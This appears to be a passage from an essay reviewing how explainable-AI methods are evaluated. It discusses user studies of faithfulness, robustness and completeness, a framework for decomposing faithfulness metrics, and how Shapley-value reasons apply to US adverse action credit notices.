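The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven were significant among all participants and 13 among the higher-scoring half, and none was significant in the opposite direction. Groups of ten can reveal only large differences, so the ten that were not significant among all participants are weak evidence against the simulations. But the 13 significant results are also weaker evidence for the simulations than they seem, because selecting people by their scores removes much of the random variation that a significance test has to account for.

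Nofshin and colleagues deliberately chose toy models that force a trade-off between properties. The study is therefore evidence that an explanation's properties can affect how well people do a task, but not that they often do so with real models.

### What "faithful" and "robust" meant in these tasks

The forbidden-feature result depends as much on completeness as on correctness. The sparse explanation kept the two largest attributions and reported every other feature as 0. The model sometimes gave the forbidden feature a small weight, such as 0.05, which the explanation showed as 0. The interface described features with values near 0 as having little influence, so a feature the explanation left out looked like one the model didn't use.

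The what-if result is harder to interpret. The model for this task added a wave to a straight-line trend:

f(x) = Σ [5·sin(20xᵢ) + wᵢxᵢ]

For one feature, the trend weight w was 20. The slope of the wave varies between −100 and 100, so the total slope can be as low as −80. An attribution that matches the slope would then suggest that raising the feature lowers the output. But in the study's example screen, a feature changes by 15. A rise of that size adds 300 through the trend, and the wave can subtract at most 10.

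The robust explanation consisted of the true trend weights, so it gave the right answer to such questions. Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness on inputs within 0.05 of the original, where the robust explanation had an error of 23.7 and the faithful one had an error of 3.3. The robust explanation would have scored better if they had measured faithfulness on changes of 15. People may therefore have benefited because the explanation was correct over the distance the questions covered, not because it was robust. An explanation with every trend weight reversed would have been just as robust but would have misled people.

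The results for the sparse and robust explanation support this reading. It was also the same for every input, but its two numbers came from a random search and it left out the other features. The better-performing half of participants did worse with it than with the true trend weights.

Some participants who had the robust explanation didn't use it and instead worked out the trend from the solved examples, perhaps because an explanation that never changes is easy to ignore.

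Other researchers have started to use these results as general guidance. Tadesse and colleagues, whose method lets users weight properties to suit a task, list three tasks with a preferred property for each, and cite this study for two of them. Their choice for auditing seems reasonable, but they should probably specify the size of the change when they put robustness above faithfulness for what-if questions.

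### What people say they want

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers who owned financial assets. Participants rated how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for different uses, on a five-point scale. The experts considered six uses, and the online workers considered all of these except model improvement. The table gives some of the combined ratings.

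| Quality | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision | Learning about the subject | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Stability | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |

Faithfulness had the highest average rating over all uses. The rating for completeness depended much more on the use, differing by nearly a full point between decisions and audits. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, which a single decision rarely requires. Stability ranked first for learning about a subject, where people want patterns that hold beyond one case.

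Participants also gave high ratings to whether an explanation conveys the AI's uncertainty and whether it states its own limits, two qualities that researchers seldom measure. They rated compactness and coherence near the bottom.

These answers support the idea that different uses need different information, but they narrow the choice of properties only a little. For making a decision, six qualities had ratings within 0.4 points of one another. The answers are also opinions about imagined situations, and Liao and colleagues caution that the samples were small and that people's behaviour may differ from their answers.

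Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to set weights for a combined score for each use. The ratings can suggest which properties to measure, but not how much of one is worth giving up for another. Someone who considers correctness indispensable can give it no more than a 5, and someone who considers stability merely useful may give it a 4. In the earlier example, method A was more correct and method B was more robust, so A scores higher overall only if correctness gets more than 57% of the weight. If the ratings for faithfulness and stability set the weights, correctness gets between 50% and 54% in all six uses, and B scores higher every time, even for an audit.

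### Whether better scores help people

Screening explanation methods by their properties makes sense only if better scores lead to better results for people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this for correctness with 200 participants. They added a peak or a valley to each of a set of random curves, and a simulated AI classified each curve by which one was added. The curves already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. To vary correctness, they shifted the heatmap's highlighted region so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added peak or valley.

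Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

This is good evidence that correctness can affect understanding, because the heatmaps differed in nothing else. Performance fell clearly when correctness dropped from 85% to 70%, but hardly at all with further drops. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. If other tasks have similar thresholds, a correctness score could help exclude bad methods without being much use for ranking good ones.

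Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance while others did very well. The heatmaps showed where to look, but participants still had to discover that they were looking for a peak or a valley. An explanation can therefore contain the information a task requires and still not help.

Baer and colleagues knew the right answer for every curve, but developers usually have to estimate correctness with metrics such as deletion. The evidence for those metrics is weaker. In a study that Baer and colleagues cite, Colin and colleagues found no clear link between correctness metrics and people's ability to predict image classifiers' outputs. On some datasets, people did worse with explanations that scored higher. The explanations also differed in complexity and appearance, which may have hidden a benefit of correctness.

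*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested common metrics in a more realistic setting. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they represent a missing feature. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, one version of the explanation.

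None of the versions made their decisions reliably more accurate than they were with no explanation. But three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a warning of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's advice.

None of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and more compact explanations were associated with lower confidence. The version that used zero as its baseline value scored best on deletion, but its odds of being rated "clear" were 43% below average. Another version scored best on compactness and insertion, but its odds of being rated "clear" were 32% below average.

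This is strong evidence against using these metrics to predict whether people will find an explanation clear, but weaker evidence against using them to screen for correctness. A true explanation of a doubtful prediction should lower people's confidence, so a good correctness metric need not predict confidence. And since no version improved accuracy, there was little benefit for any metric to predict.

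These results probably differ from Nofshin and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A fraud analyst can reach a decision from the case details and the model's score, while someone who has to say whether the model used a forbidden feature has little information besides the explanation. Screening by properties seems most promising for the second kind of task. A developer should first check whether people need an explanation at all.

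### Correctness as an incomplete requirement

Even if a use clearly calls for correctness, a developer still has to choose a metric for it. Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to justify that choice. They rewrite eight faithfulness metrics, including infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as combinations of three choices:

- *comparisons*: which altered inputs to compare with the original
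- *assessment*: which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour
- *aggregation*: how to combine the assessments into one score

Four of the metrics show how the choices vary.

| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | the score falls a lot | none needed |
| Incremental deletion | the input without the top feature, the top two, and so on | the score falls a lot | average |
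| Insertion | a blurred input with the top feature restored, the top two, and so on | the score is high | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | the input without random sets of features | the drop follows the attribution's total for the set | correlation |

Comprehensiveness and incremental deletion test for the same response and differ mainly in their comparisons. The choice of comparison was also a problem in the what-if task, where the ranking of two explanations depended on whether the comparison changed a feature by 0.05 or by 15.

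Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why faithfulness metrics disagree. First, researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do of fairness. One researcher might require the model's internal computation to run through the features in the explanation, while another might require only that the output fall when those features are removed. Second, researchers may share an idea that is too general to measure until someone fills in the details, which Shanklin and colleagues call a specification. Third, they may also agree on the details, but measure the same quantity with different errors.

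The disagreement seems to come mainly from how the metrics are specified. Rival ideas don't seem to explain it, because all eight metrics check an explanation's claim against the model's outputs. Measurement error doesn't explain it either, because the metrics would define different quantities even if everyone calculated them perfectly.

They also have an argument that does not depend on the eight metrics. An explanation does not by itself settle what it claims, so someone has to choose a reading before anyone can test its accuracy. For example, people can read an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking of features, or as a way to pick out the top few features.

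That last argument is the most convincing. The case against rival ideas is weaker, because the framework admits only metrics that judge explanations by the model's outputs. A researcher who cares about internal computation would reject that standard. When two programs give the same outputs by different routes, the disagreement really is about what an explanation should be faithful to. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of metric they studied, and that limited conclusion seems right.

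### What US credit notices settle

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to *adverse action notices*. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. It does not prescribe a single method for selecting reasons or require the lender to explain how each factor counted.

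Lawmakers wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

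Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices of equal length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with those of the reference profile. A notice scores well if the risk falls most when the replaced group includes many of the factors the notice names. Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the purpose of the notices justifies two of the choices in this metric.

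They conclude that it justifies a reference profile close to the standard for approval. In the notice, the bank has to explain why it refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. A profile near the standard also shows applicants where they fell short, while a much stronger one might draw attention to differences that did not matter. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a profile near the standard, but their illustration sets every feature at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction.

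This narrows the choice but doesn't complete it. Suppose a bank adds points for income and credit history and approves anyone with at least 10, and an applicant has 4 for each. The profiles (6, 4), (4, 6) and (5, 5) all just pass. If we compare the applicant with the first profile, the reason for refusal is income. With the second, it is credit history, and with the third, it is both equally. The regulator's average would determine which comparison to use, but the principle of staying close to the standard does not.

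Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
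| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and credit enquiries. If the record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would not lead them to check it, even though correcting it would help them most.

Ranking factors by the last column would not solve the problem. The notice would name credit history and credit use, but improving both lowers the risk by only 4, while improving one of them and the late payments lowers it by 7. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that if either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, improving one alone changes nothing, so this ranking would score both at zero.

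The rules do not specify whether a "principal reason" is a factor that contributed heavily to the decision or one that the applicant would gain most by changing. A bank that uses Shapley values has chosen the first meaning and should be able to defend that choice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choices of assessment and aggregation for later work.

### Comparing results across uses

Choosing properties and metrics to suit each use makes results harder to compare. One study might measure correctness for credit notices, using a barely approved applicant as the reference, and another might measure it for audits, using a baseline value of zero. If the first study reported a score of 0.8 and the second 0.7, readers could not tell from those scores which explanation method is more correct.

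Scores can still be compared within a stated use. If two studies of credit notices use the same reference profile, comparisons, assessment and aggregation, their scores can be used to rank methods for that purpose. We lose little by giving up wider comparisons, because "faithfulness" scores reported without a stated use often measure different things.

Choosing properties by use works only if researchers describe the use in enough detail. "Answering what-if questions" is too broad, because the best explanation may depend on how large a change the question asks about. "Predicting the output" may also be too broad, since time pressure can change which explanation helps most. But if every paper defines its own narrow use, results will be hard to compare across papers, and researchers could pick the use that suits their method.

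Shared benchmarks for a few common uses would reduce both problems. Researchers could also publish the model's outputs for every altered input they tested. In Shanklin and colleagues' framework, the assessment depends only on the explanation and those outputs. Other researchers could therefore score the same explanations for a different use without access to the model, as long as that use required the same comparisons.
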